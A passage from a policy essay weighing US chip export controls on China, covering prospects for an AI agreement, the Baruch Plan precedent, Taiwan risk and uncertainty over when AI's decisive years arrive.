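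Public statements like these do not show what Beijing would accept in private. In the same month, around a Chinese state visit, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, so the controls have evidently not prevented all cooperation. The IFP report on automated AI research recommends using the two governments' existing talks to prepare ways of verifying a future agreement.

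Denial might even help bring about an agreement. Anthropic argues that safety talks with China are more likely to succeed if the United States defends its lead in compute. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, also sees the threat of restricting trade as leverage. But he thinks China will refuse any deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States would have to offer a slowdown that binds both countries. Amodei's plan to widen the American lead while seeking cooperation fits poorly with that condition.

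The nuclear case is a warning, because the United States did not secure an agreement to control the bomb while it alone had one. In June 1946 it offered to give up its bombs under the Baruch Plan, but only after an international system of control was working. The Soviet Union would have had to forgo a bomb while America still had some. It refused, and three years later it tested its own.

A large lead could also be dangerous. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work if it thought an American lead was about to become permanent. A war over Taiwan would cut off America's supply of advanced chips.

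### If the decisive years come later

The case for accepting the drawbacks of denial is strongest if a great deal will be decided in the next few years. The AI Futures Project expected the crucial period to be 2027 and 2028, when China would still depend partly on smuggled chips. It acknowledged that China would be in a strong position if that period came in the 2030s instead. It thought China might make large numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s if enforcement was mediocre. Strict controls that also covered equipment and components could delay that until later in the decade.

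Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* questions whether any such period exists. It argues that AI has no finish line and that competitors will copy each advance, and notes that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. If this is right, a delay of a few months protects no lasting advantage, while American firms lose sales and Chinese chipmakers gain customers. The United States could then reasonably sell China more chips while keeping its controls on chipmaking machines.

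A government that does not know which view is right faces unequal risks. If it withholds chips now and the decisive years turn out to be far off, it can start selling later, although it cannot undo any boost it has given to Chinese chipmaking. If it sells chips now and the decisive years turn out to be close, the chips will already be in Chinese data centres.
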